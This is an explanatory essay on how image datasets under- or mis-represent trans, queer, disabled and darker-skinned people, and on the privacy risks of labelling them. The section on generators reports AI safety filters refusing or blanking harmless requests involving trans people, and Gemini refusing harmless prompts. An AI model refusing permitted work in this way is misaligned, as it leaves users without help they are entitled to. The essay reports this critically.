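# Representative image datasets and the risks of labelling marginalised people

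## What is a labelled dataset of people, and why can a better one be dangerous?

A labelled dataset of people is a collection of pictures, each with a description of the person in it, such as a caption, a name, a skin-tone number or a gender. Developers of artificial intelligence use these datasets as training data, the examples from which a model learns a task such as spotting pedestrians or drawing a picture from a written request. They also use them as evaluation data, which they keep out of training to test the model afterwards. A benchmark is a test set that developers publish so that others can compare results on it.

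Most large image datasets come from the web, where some groups of people appear rarely, or only in a few poses and settings. A group is under-represented when a dataset has too few examples of it, or too narrow a range of them, for a model to treat it well. The usual remedy is to collect more pictures of these people and record who they are. For transgender and other queer people, disabled people and people with darker skin, this can be dangerous. Anyone with the resulting file can look up who is gay, trans or disabled, and in some places the police, an employer or a relative might use that information against them.

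### What one record holds

CommonPool, released in 2023, is one of the largest public collections of images paired with text, with 12.8 billion pairs. Its curators distribute the collection as a table that lists each image's web address, the text that accompanied it online and some technical details. A script then downloads the pictures from those addresses. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection and searched it for personal information.

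One of the pictures they found shows a couple. The caption gives the name of a high-school student and places the student at a queer event. It came from a news site: the student had given an interview and sent in the photograph for the article. (Hong and colleagues changed the details before printing the example, so that nobody could trace it.)

The image shows a face, a body, clothes and a background. The caption links these to a name and an occasion, and the web address leads back to the interview. CommonPool also stores the position of each face that a detection program found, so that the script can blur it. A user can switch off the blurring and use the same positions to cut out the faces. Cameras also write Exif tags into picture files, and these may include the time, the owner's name and the place. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. When Hong and colleagues extracted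 the tags again for 5,000 of them, 28.6 percent had a precise latitude and longitude, and about 6 percent of those also included a full name.

Nobody entered "queer" in this table as a label; the word happened to be in the caption. The search found 21 other records whose captions gave a full name beside an LGBTQ+ identity. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about twenty thousand such records, and probably more, since the search covered only English text and a short list of keywords. A dataset built to improve representation records these identities deliberately, as sensitive labels, which are statements about a person's race, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or similar trait. These labels can be self-reported by the person in the picture or inferred, meaning guessed by an annotator or a program. An inferred label may be wrong and can still harm the person it describes.

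Taking a picture down does not remove the other information about it from the dataset. By April 2025 about a fifth of the image links in the sample had stopped working, but the captions, addresses and technical details were still in the table.

### Two needs that people confuse

Suppose a car maker trains a system to detect pedestrians and worries that it overlooks wheelchair users. The system needs many street pictures that include wheelchair users, with a box marking each of them as a person, but the dataset doesn't need to label anyone as disabled.

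Suppose a system that detects people is tested on 1,100 pictures and misses the person in 42 of them, an overall error rate of 3.8 percent. If 100 of the pictures show wheelchair users and 12 of the misses are among those pictures, the error rate is 12 percent for wheelchair users and 3 percent for everyone else. This nine-point difference is the performance gap, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which pictures belong to which group.

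Training requires varied images, while checking for bias requires labels that sort people into groups. A group can benefit from varied training images without anyone labelling its members. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that keeps training separate from group labelling. It has 103.8 million images for training text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description. Four captioning programs wrote the captions needed for training. Group labels were used only for an audit, in which another model looked at about 5 million of the images and guessed cultural origin, skin tone, gender and age group. It was told to name the visual evidence first and to answer "unknown" where there was too little. European and North American settings dominated, and the lightest and darkest skin tones were both scarce.

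This separation is incomplete in two ways. First, for a text-to-image model, the caption can itself be a sensitive label, because the model learns what to draw for "a trans woman at her desk" from pictures with similar captions. Second, group labels are useful for training once they exist. Aubin and colleagues suggest that users re-weight the collection with its group labels to make it more balanced.

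Such an audit also cannot cover every trait. A program can estimate skin tone from a photograph, with errors, but it cannot determine sexual orientation or a disability that does not show, and the MONET audit did not attempt either. Labels for these traits are reliable only when the people pictured supply them. They also reveal the most, since a stranger with the same photograph would not otherwise know.

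### Why some people are missing

Web scraping, the automatic copying of pages, reproduces whatever is already online. CommonPool's script kept only images with alt-text, the short description that a website can add for blind readers and search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 22 percent of home-page images on the million most popular sites had no alt-text.

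Much of what remains then fails a filter. A common one uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, u and v, which point in similar directions when the text fits the image. The filter computes their similarity,

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

and discards the pair if s falls below a threshold. Hong and colleagues ran the filter on 12.8 million CommonPool pairs with the threshold at 0.243, which keeps the top 30 percent. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" failed at much higher rates than captions with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, the unfiltered data had 42 percent more faces that a commercial program classed as male than as female. After filtering the surplus was 64 percent. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification: the filter removes proportionally more of a group that was already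 scarce.

This does not happen to every group. When they sorted the same faces by resemblance to people who had reported their own race, pictures closest to the Black faces passed the filter most often and pictures closest to the Asian faces least often. All these categories are inferred, and an identity word in a caption is only a rough sign of who is in the picture. A lower pass rate also doesn't prove that the filter reacts to identity itself, because some groups' pictures may come from sites that write poor descriptions. Whatever the cause, groups with lower pass rates make up a smaller share of the dataset after filtering than before.

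Other filters remove sexual content, and the evidence about them is thinner. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 16 queer researchers and technologists examined four kinds of AI system, including a program that deletes sexually explicit images from social media. The four people assigned to that program argued that such systems flag drag performers and transgender creators regardless of context. MONET's makers deleted any image that at least one of several detectors flagged, and accepted some false alarms. If the detectors do misjudge queer bodies as those four participants described, this rule deletes every image that any one detector wrongly flags.

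Labelling can also remove people from a dataset. For FairFace, a set of face images meant to be balanced by race, paid crowd workers guessed each person's race, gender and age, and images on which no two workers agreed were discarded. The legal scholar Alice Xiang has pointed out that the discarded images may be those of people who do not fit the categories neatly, such as multiracial, non-binary or transgender people.

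Finally, some pictures never go online. The workshop participants observed that queer creators learn to censor themselves because they expect a platform's moderation program to remove their work. People who fear arrest, dismissal or their own families probably hold back far more, but a 90-minute session with 16 conference-goers is too little evidence to establish this. A scraped dataset can't show it either, because it doesn't include the pictures people decided not to post.

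### Being seen and being mis-seen

Staying out of the data can also harm people. Image generators have drawn queer people as a stereotype with purple hair, according to an April 2024 *Wired* investigation summarised in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025). This is a representational harm, the harm of being shown falsely, demeaningly or not at all. *The Gender Panopticon*, by the legal scholars Katyal and Jung, describes how the law recognises a growing range of gender identities while institutions rely more and more on surveillance technology that can sort people only into male and female. Such systems fail to recognise non-binary and transgender people. An obvious fix is to collect labelled pictures of them, but the same pictures could be used to train a surveillance system to pick them out.

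Xiang (2022), who heads AI ethics at Sony, defines three useful terms for this dilemma in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*. People are "seen" when developers collect and process images of their faces or bodies to build a computer vision system. They are "unseen" when the development data contains no images of them or of people like them. They are "mis-seen" when the finished system fails to detect them, confuses them with someone else or describes them wrongly.

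Xiang illustrates the harm of being seen with a lawsuit over Facebook's automatic suggestions of whom to tag in a photograph. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had used facial recognition on them without proper consent. A US appeals court worried that a face template, the set of measurements a program uses to recognise a face, could identify the same person in a surveillance photograph from the street. Facebook settled for $650 million. The case of Nijeer Parks, a Black man, illustrates the harm of being mis-seen. In 2019 a facial recognition program wrongly picked him out, and police arrested him. He was in jail for ten days, and his defence cost him almost $5,000 before the case ended for lack of evidence.

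Smaller failures add up too. Xiang imagines a day on which a phone, a ticket gate, a café till and an office door each fail to recognise the same person, and in the evening the lights go out because the building's sensors detect nobody inside. Most of these failures would not be grounds for a lawsuit.

Xiang concludes that being left out of training data does not protect people from being misidentified. Police forces have used facial recognition on communities of colour even though it identifies their members less reliably. She also argues, more disputably, that surveillance does its harm when someone deploys a system, and that inclusion in the training data adds little to that harm. A face among millions of anonymous training images does not put its owner on a watch list. The dangerous collection is the reference set, which holds the known faces that a system compares with each new one.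 Xiang bases a possible exception to privacy law on this difference.

The argument is strong for anonymous pictures, though Xiang concedes that reverse image search has made it much easier to put a name to an unknown face. It is weaker for a record like the student's, which lists the name and the identity together in plain text. A person with ill intent could find that record with a text search, without facial recognition. As labels become more informative, the danger depends less on whether anyone deploys a model.

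### Group, country and year

How much a label gives away depends partly on the trait. Skin tone is usually visible in the photograph, so labelling it reveals no secret, but the label lets someone sort a million faces in seconds. That sorting is the danger for the Uyghurs, an ethnic minority whom the Chinese government tracks. A label for sexual orientation generally discloses something that the image does not. A label may also disclose a past that a trans person's neighbours and colleagues know nothing about. Some signs of disability, such as a wheelchair, are visible, but epilepsy mostly is not. Hong and colleagues found scanned CVs in CommonPool that disclosed disability status, and people had presumably written these CVs for employers of their own choosing.

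Where a caption is read matters as much. According to ILGA World's *Pride Month* update, 65 United Nations member states criminalise consensual same-sex acts. Seven prescribe the death penalty, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew*. A caption that is unremarkable in a Dublin newspaper could be used as evidence in one of these states, and a dataset on a public server is available in both places.

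Laws can also become harsher. In 2025 the number of states that criminalise same-sex acts rose for the first time in almost a decade. Burkina Faso introduced its first such law, and Trinidad and Tobago reversed its decriminalisation ruling. Someone in Trinidad and Tobago may have posted a captioned photograph while same-sex acts were legal there. CommonPool draws on copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, so it could include such a photograph. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets some 2.2 million times by the time Hong and colleagues examined it, and neither the person in the picture nor the curators can withdraw the photograph from those copies.

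## What happens to people the data leave out, and how far does adding data help?

The first widely known measurements of a performance gap came from tests of programs that analyse faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. They first examined two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6 percent of the people in one and 86.2 percent in the other had lighter skin, so a company testing on either could easily have overlooked a fault that affected only darker-skinned people. They therefore built their own benchmark from portraits of members of parliament in African and European countries, balanced by gender and skin type. The programs misjudged up to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

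The audited programs showed some gap between men and women and between lighter and darker skin, but the differences grew when the auditors looked at both traits together. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published audits of algorithms, points out that an audit reporting only one trait at a time would have understated the problem.

In 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a re-test, *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites this as evidence that companies respond when auditors publish separate results for each group. The effect may not extend far beyond the audited companies. *Saving Face* (2020) compared Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai and found notably larger gaps in gender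 classification at Clarifai, the only one of the three whose classifier nobody had publicly audited for that task.

So companies could shrink the gap quickly once they had a reason to. The audits don't show how they did it, because auditors see only a program's answers. A company might have collected more faces, changed its model, or both. And a lower error rate doesn't help non-binary people if the program can answer only "man" or "woman".

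### What image generators draw

A text-to-image model can do harm even when its pictures are technically excellent. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) put gender terms into ten sentence templates, such as "Portrait of a smiling (trans status) person stroking their dog lying on couch", and ran the resulting 231 prompts through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six annotators then answered concrete questions about 984 of the images, such as whether the picture contained a flag or implied nudity.

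Nudity appeared in 12 percent of the images for trans terms and in 14 percent of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for a gender identity outside man and woman. Both rates were significantly higher than for prompts that did not specify whether the person was trans. More than a quarter of the images for non-binary terms contained text or symbols, and 18 percent of those for "queer" contained a flag. The two-spirit figures looked the least realistic and often wore an approximation of traditional dress.

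The developers' safety filters caused a second problem. Stable Diffusion's filter replaced some images with a black square, most often when the prompt contained "transgender", yet it let pornographic images through. DALL·E 2 refused some requests for a trans person stroking a dog, apparently because of the word "stroking", but accepted the same sentence about a "woman". A trans user could receive a sexualised picture or no picture at all. These models date from 2021 and 2022, and researchers would need to repeat the test to know whether current models still do this.

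There is more evidence about disabled people. In a 2024 study by Kelly Avery Mack and others, people with a variety of disabilities identified 17 kinds of stereotype in generated images. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: unhappy-looking people in wheelchairs, wrongly drawn assistive devices, and a style borrowed from superhero or horror films. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, followed up by using an object-detection program to count what the pictures contained. For "a person with a disability", nearly every image contained a wheelchair. For "chronic illness", the model often drew people in hospital beds with their faces covered.

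In the United States, 28.7 percent of adults have a disability and 12.2 percent have a mobility impairment, according to figures cited in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026). Even if everyone with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, which is far from true, a representative set of pictures of disabled adults would show wheelchairs less than half the time.

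Lichtenberg and colleagues also ran the largest test of whether newer models still do this. They wrote 352 prompts, from "Photo of a Person" to "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book", and generated 20 images for each with 17 models, or 119,680 images in all. The models ranged from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Google's Nano Banana. One program cut out the main person in each image, another sorted the cut-outs into ten clusters by appearance, and a third described them. Wheelchairs dominated two clusters. Prompts containing "disabled" or "mobility impaired" produced 90 percent of the images in one and 81 percent in the other. All 17 models mostly drew a wheelchair in response to those words.

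Older white women also appeared 19.6 times as often when the prompt said "mobility impaired" as when it mentioned no disability, while young white women appeared about a fifth as often. These figures depend on a program's guesses about age, race and gender, and no disabled people rated the images. The wheelchair finding is more reliable because a program can recognise a wheelchair more accurately than someone's race. WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) found the same default to wheelchairs in video. Reporters asked Sora ten times for "A disabled person" and got ten people in wheelchairs, none of them moving.

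Other old faults have largely gone, at least from the best commercial systems. For *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed more pictures of people with artificial limbs, so they used six image editors to change the pose of people in existing photographs and inspected 100 results from each. Google's Nano Banana 2 kept the prosthesis or residual limb as it was in 96. GPT Image 2 kept it in all 100, but clearly changed the pose in only 36. Qwen-Image-Edit kept it in 28 and FireRed-Image-Edit in 20. Keeping a prosthesis that is already in a photograph is easier than drawing one from a sentence, so this doesn't prove that the same systems would work well from a written request, but it does show that a user starting with a good photograph can now get a usable result.

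Some quality checks could undo this progress. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) includes instructions for a program that checks generated people for distorted bodies, and one of the errors it lists is that "required limbs are absent". A developer who trained a generator to avoid everything such a check flags would probably also train it to avoid people with amputations, even if the training data included many photographs of them.

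### How much should more images help?

If a model does badly on a group because it has seen too few examples, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Rolf and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offer a formula for what to expect:

E ≈ a · m^(−p) + b · n^(−q) + δ

E is the model's error on one group, m is the number of training images of that group, and n is the total number of training images. The other letters are constants that differ between groups. Researchers estimate them by training the same model many times on subsets of different sizes and fitting the curve to the resulting errors.

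The term with m covers what a model can learn only from images of the group, such as how a person in a wheelchair looks behind a parked car. The term with n covers what it can learn from images of anyone, such as what a street looks like. The constant δ is the error that remains however many images the developer adds. It can come from blurred photographs, wrong labels, a badly chosen category or a model too simple for the task.

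If p is one half, the group's own term is inversely proportional to the square root of its sample size. Going from 100 to 400 images then halves the term, because the square root doubles from 10 to 20. For a group that already has 10,000 images, adding 300 more cuts the term by only about 1.5 percent.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the full formula a and b are both 1, q is also one half, and the floor is 3 percent. A group with 100 images in a dataset that has 10,000 images of everyone else has an error of about 10 + 1 + 3 = 14 percent. With 400 images the error is about 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 percent, and with 10,000 it is about 4.7 percent. The first 300 added images therefore remove five percentage points of error, and the next 9,600 remove a little over four.

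Whether more data can close the gap depends on the error floor. If both groups have the same constants, both reach 4.7 percent error once they are equally represented. If the smaller group's floor is 8 percent instead, its error ends at 9.7 percent, and collecting more data will not close the five-point gap.

Someone whose picture is labelled "transgender" runs much the same risk whether it is the hundredth picture in the dataset or the ten-thousandth, but the later picture improves the model less. On these numbers, a developer who has a few hundred good pictures has a strong case for examining the error that more data would not remove before asking thousands more people to take that risk.

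Testing also needs images, and the square root works the same way here. An error rate e measured on k images has a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/k). For the detector in the earlier example, which missed 12 of 100 wheelchair users, the standard error is about 3 points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 6 and 18 percent. Qi and colleagues had this problem with artificial limbs. The test set they started from had only 38 prosthetic elbows, so a single mistake changed the score by 2.6 points. They raised the number to 129.

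### Do the extra images help in practice?

The clearest success is in diagnosing skin disease. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin conditions diagnosed by biopsy, from similar numbers of patients with light, medium and dark skin. Three existing diagnostic programs did much worse on these photographs than their developers had reported, and worse on dark skin than on light. The researchers then fine-tuned the programs, continuing their training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and the gap between light and dark skin closed. A few hundred images were enough, as expected on the steep part of the curve.

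The labels may have mattered as much as the images. Daneshjou and colleagues also asked dermatologists to judge the photographs by eye, and they too did worse on dark skin. Many datasets take their labels from such judgements. A developer who collected thousands of pictures of dark skin and had doctors label them by sight would be adding the doctors' mistakes along with the images.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured what this can do. They took seven datasets, two of them medical images, and damaged the training part on purpose. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed the label on some of its positive cases to negative, as happens when doctors overlook illness in patients of one kind. They left the test data alone. Their main measure was

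gap = (share of true cases caught in the advantaged group) − (share caught in the disadvantaged group).

A gap of 0.09 means that the program detects nine fewer of every 100 true cases in the disadvantaged group than in the other. The table gives the average over ten training runs for the two image datasets and one set of census records.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Unaltered data | Group removed from training | One fifth of its positive labels flipped | All its positive labels flipped |
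|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, darkest skin types | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census records, women (predicting income) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

Removing a group altogether made the gap significantly worse for the X-rays and for women in the census records. In the other comparisons, the gap stayed about the same or shrank. Wrong labels did far more damage. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation in training data and pay too little attention to biased labels.

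Bad labels can hurt one group more than others when a model can tell the groups apart. A separate program could tell women's X-rays from men's almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. If many sick women are labelled healthy, a model that can tell the X-rays apart can learn to call women healthy. When the data reveal less about group membership, the harm spreads across everyone and the gap between groups grows less.

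Their most provocative result is that leaving the group out can be better than including it with bad labels. With one fifth of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons. But most of those differences were well within the variation between training runs, and the result is clear only in the comparison of unmarried with married people in the census records, so it would be unwise to plan a dataset around it.

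The skin result also needs care because Ceccon and colleagues counted skin types 1 to 4 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale as light, so the model trained without "dark" images was still trained on plenty of images of brown skin. Daneshjou and colleagues tested the programs they repaired on photographs that came from a different source than the programs' original training data and had more reliable labels. Together, the two studies suggest that a modest number of accurately labelled images can help a great deal when a model has been trained on almost nothing like them, and that a larger number with doubtful labels may not help at all.

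Both studies also concern classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. A classifier trained without images of dark skin can still recognise a tumour by its outline, but an image generator cannot draw a white cane if its training data included none. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a reason to neglect inclusion. They advise giving testing priority over training when carefully labelled images are scarce, since testing needs far fewer people.

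A racially balanced dataset does not always produce the least biased face recognition model. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) trained models on different racial mixtures. A model trained only on African faces showed less racial bias than one trained on equal numbers from each group, and mixtures with extra African faces also gave fairer results than equal ones. Rolf's formula allows for this. If one group's constant a is 1.5 times another's and the square-root relationship holds, that group needs 1.5² = 2.25 times as many images to bring its term down to the same size.

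Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding pictures of people already in the dataset, instead of new people, could raise accuracy across racial groups. A developer could therefore expose fewer people, although each of them would become easier to recognise.

Equal numbers did not remove the accuracy gap between men and women in face recognition either. These systems give two photographs a similarity score and declare a match when it passes a threshold. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) found that two photographs of the same woman tend to score lower than two of the same man, while photographs of two different women tend to score higher than those of two different men. The two ranges of scores are closer together for women, so the system makes more mistakes with women at any threshold. The pattern held for African-American, Caucasian and Asian faces. It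 also persisted when the researchers kept only neutral expressions, when they removed pictures with hair or a hat over the forehead, and when they trained a model from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of images.

Sometimes the labelling scheme is the problem, as Qi and colleagues found with programs that locate a person's joints. The standard scheme marks 17 points on the body and cannot record that an elbow is missing. Programs trained on it place elbows and wrists on mechanical arms or in empty air. More photographs of amputees, labelled the same way, would only have made the programs do this more consistently. Qi and colleagues added a label that marks each joint as biological, prosthetic or absent.

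They then searched social media and the web for images but found only 1,807 new photographs of sufficient quality. They kept 437 of these for testing and used the rest as starting points for generated images, discarding about 62 percent of the generated ones for faults such as impossible limbs. The share of prosthetic elbows among all elbows rose from 0.19 to 5.81 percent. Ordinary training still often gave poor results, because it treated every joint as independent and could predict a living wrist below an amputated elbow. Penalising such combinations during training raised accuracy on the rare prosthetic joints by 2 to 6 percent.

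The choice of model mattered more than that. With the same images and procedure, the best model correctly identified 85.9 percent of absent joints, and one of the smallest identified 27.7 percent. A team that tried only the small model might have concluded that it needed thousands more photographs of amputees.

### Why generators exaggerate

Even perfectly proportional data might not give a generator proportional pictures. Many image generators use a technique called guidance, which pushes each picture to fit the prompt more closely. In idealised form, the chance of producing an image x for a caption c is proportional to

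P(x) · P(c | x)^w

Here P(x) is how common the image is in the training data, P(c | x) is how likely it is to carry the caption, and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 the generator reproduces the mixture in its data. Higher values favour images that are more likely to carry the caption.

Suppose that half of the training pictures captioned "a disabled person" show a wheelchair, and that a picture with a wheelchair is six times as likely to carry this caption as a picture without one. At w = 1, half of the generated people use wheelchairs. At w = 2 the odds become six to one, or 86 percent, and at w = 3 they become 36 to one, or 97 percent. These numbers are invented, and real generators follow the formula only roughly, but a mild skew in the data can become a near-certainty in the generated pictures. To get back to half at w = 3, a developer would need a training set in which wheelchairs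 were rare among the captioned pictures, which would misrepresent disabled people by showing too few wheelchair users.

The measurements of Lichtenberg and colleagues fit this account. They used CLIP, which developers also use to filter web data, to score how well each image matched a prompt about disability. They also measured variety by roughly counting the visually distinct pictures in each set. The wheelchair clusters matched the text best and had the least variety. A CLIP filter may therefore select stereotypical images before training begins, keeping the captioned photograph of a wheelchair user and discarding that of a deaf man at his desk. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that programs trained on the ratings of disability communities agree with those communities significantly better than CLIP does.

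Image generators can also misrepresent a group that the prompt names. *Exclusive Flux* (Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the image generator Flux with 30 prompts for couples and 160 images for each. When the prompt gave no further description, 96.9 percent of the couples were a man and a woman. For "gay couple", 79.4 percent were two men, and for "lesbian couple", 74.4 percent were two women. For "same-sex couple", 82.5 percent were a man and a woman, and most of the images were pornographic. Across all prompts, 54.4 percent of the gay men were partly or wholly naked, compared with 14.7 percent of the heterosexual men.

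The model could evidently generate images of two men together, so a shortage of such pictures cannot be the whole explanation. It apparently associated the phrase "same-sex" with sex. Better captions might fix this more easily than adding photographs, though the captions would also be sensitive labels. The researchers judged gender by conventional appearance, which makes their figures for non-binary couples much less reliable than those for two men.

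### Rewriting the prompt instead

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and alter users' prompts. When someone types "a surgeon", a language model expands the prompt before the image generator receives it, and may add a gender, an ethnicity or a setting. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT refined users' prompts for DALL·E 3, and notes that OpenAI has acknowledged taking steps to diversify pictures when a prompt does not specify a group. This method has an advantage for people who would be at risk in a dataset, because it requires no photograph of anyone and no record of who is gay or disabled.

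Developers can greatly change whom a model draws. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), two Stable Diffusion models drew men in 100 and 98 percent of their pictures of a surgeon, and Meta's Emu did so in 82 percent, but OpenAI's model drew women in 82 percent. Images scraped from the web alone are unlikely to have produced that last figure. The probable cause is prompt rewriting or something like it, though the comparison cannot prove this.

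In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for historical scenes, and some of the pictures showed German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google mentioned only tuning, but outside researchers suspected that the system was adding ethnic terms to users' prompts.

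The mistake was applying one rule to every request. A program that rewrites prompts has to distinguish a request for "a nurse", which leaves ethnicity open, from one for a German soldier in 1943, which largely settles it. A fixed instruction to add diversity cannot do this. OpenAI's documentation for Sora calls overcorrections potentially as harmful as the bias itself.

Rewriting prompts also cannot give a generator an ability it lacks. When "An interracial relationship" produced mostly Black couples, WIRED's reporters rewrote the prompt by hand as "a couple with one Black partner and one white partner". Half of the videos still showed two Black people, one in a white shirt and the other in a black shirt, because the generator had applied the colours to the clothes. Similarly, when Vonderhaar and colleagues asked Flux for "two male-presenting people", 48 percent of the couples were a man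 and a woman.

More detailed prompts can introduce stereotypes of their own. Tian and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL with DALL·E 3, whose developers did much more to filter its data and adjust its prompts. In both, pictures of "a person with a disability" looked most like pictures of people with mobility impairments, though the skew was weaker in DALL·E 3. For pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, an automatic analysis rated Stable Diffusion XL's as more negative, but when three people compared pairs of images, they chose the DALL·E 3 picture as more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Its scenes had more detail, which can make despair more vivid. However, there were only three raters, nobody checked their disability status, and the two models differ in too many ways to blame the prompts alone.

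Users can't be relied on to keep stereotypes out of generated images either. Mack and colleagues showed 103 people generated pictures of disabled people and gave some of them a one-page lesson on common stereotypes. The lesson made people less willing to use stereotyped images. But many participants wanted the person in the picture to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype for that reason. In a study of ten people, those who spotted a stereotype struggled to write a prompt that removed it.

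The trans and non-binary people whom Ungless and colleagues surveyed mostly rejected simple technical rules for limiting offensive images. They asked for community involvement, curated training data and a way to customise the results. Curating data requires somebody to collect pictures again. Amy Gaeta, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies how AI portrays disability and fatness, told WIRED she feared that each newly discovered bias would be used to justify more scraping.

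## What happened when such datasets were built without asking?

Researchers were already scraping the web to fill gaps like these before image generators existed. Around 2011, a student showed Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, a YouTube slideshow by a transgender person who had taken a photograph every day for two years of their transition. Ricanek worked on facial recognition and liked to look for ways to break it. He recalled in Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years* that no system would ever match those faces. The available face collections had no images from before and after hormone replacement therapy (HRT), in which sex hormones gradually change the face and body, so his team made its own.

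### A million frames of 38 people

Many trans people have posted transition timelines, videos that follow a year or more of hormone treatment. The videos are partly diaries and partly advice for other trans people, who often had few other places to find it. Ricanek's team took frames from the timelines of 38 people and announced the HRT Transgender Dataset in 2013.

The abstract of a 2014 paper by the team gives a total of more than 1.2 million images, or about 32,000 per person. The dataset's web page gave an average of 278 per person, according to The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017). That comes to about 10,600 images, presumably a selection from the larger total. The dataset's name disclosed that everyone in it was trans, so nobody needed to label the individual pictures.

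Ricanek said the purpose was border security, because a terrorist might take hormones to get past a checkpoint that used facial recognition. Vice called this virtually impossible, since a few pills do not quickly change anyone's appearance, and found no case of anyone trying it. The team compared programs that matched the whole face with programs that matched only the area around the eyes, which changed less. The best eye-area program beat two commercial systems by 76.8 and 56.2 percent at ranking the right person first.

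The team had therefore found a better way to recognise someone across a transition. That might help a trans traveller whose passport photograph no longer matches their face, but it would equally help someone trying to connect a trans woman with her former name. Ricanek, who is Black, later compared the work to reducing facial recognition's bias against people of colour, and told Vice that researchers had to be "at the table" to make such systems work properly. Keyes, who helped audit the dataset, asked how many trans scholars Ricanek had involved.

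### What the team said and what it did

The artist Adam Harvey came across the dataset in 2017 and posted about it, and reporters began to call. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin, who are both trans but are not in the dataset, then audited it in *Feeling fixes* (2022). They requested the university's records under North Carolina law and received about 90 emails, with attachments, from 2013 to 2017. The emails contradicted almost everything the team that built the dataset had said.

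| What the team told journalists and people in the dataset | What Keyes and Austin found |
|---|---|
| The videos had Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse | Every video they could identify had YouTube's standard licence, which prohibited reuse outside the site |
| The team had tried to contact the people filmed | They found no record of contact, and a 2015 email in which a team member wrote that the subjects had given no written consent |
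| Other researchers received only links to the videos | The team had also shared the complete video files through a Dropbox folder |
| Sharing stopped in 2014 | Researchers were still obtaining access in 2017, and the folder was reachable in April 2021 |

After some people took their videos down, a colleague told Ricanek in February 2015 that 13 were offline and that the team could not share images from them without permission. She asked whether she could send the cropped images to a researcher anyway. Ricanek agreed, but said he didn't want to make a habit of doing it for everyone.

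Ricanek told Vice that he had written to everyone whose contact details he could find, that nobody had refused, and that the messages disappeared when the university changed its email system. The university did lose most of its email from before 2014, so the missing records don't prove that he contacted nobody. The 2015 email is harder to explain. He also said that he had not known about the Dropbox folder and removed it as soon as the auditors told him. But VentureBeat's *How a flawed biometrics research project singled out LGBTQ+ individuals* (2022) reports that he had been copied into emails about it years earlier. Keyes and Austin wrote that the folder had no password, while Vice reported that the released emails included one. Either way, people who had kept the old emails could still open the files.

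He also told VentureBeat in his defence that 38 people are far too few to build a facial recognition system, and that the team used the images only to test existing ones. That is plausible, but testing exposed these people as much as training would have, and even a small test set has to treat the people in it properly.

### No human subjects

American universities have institutional review boards, committees that examine research on people before it starts. The Wilmington board never examined this project. It later told Keyes that no application was necessary because the images came from a public social media site. The university similarly told Vice that federal regulations do not treat publicly available data as private information.

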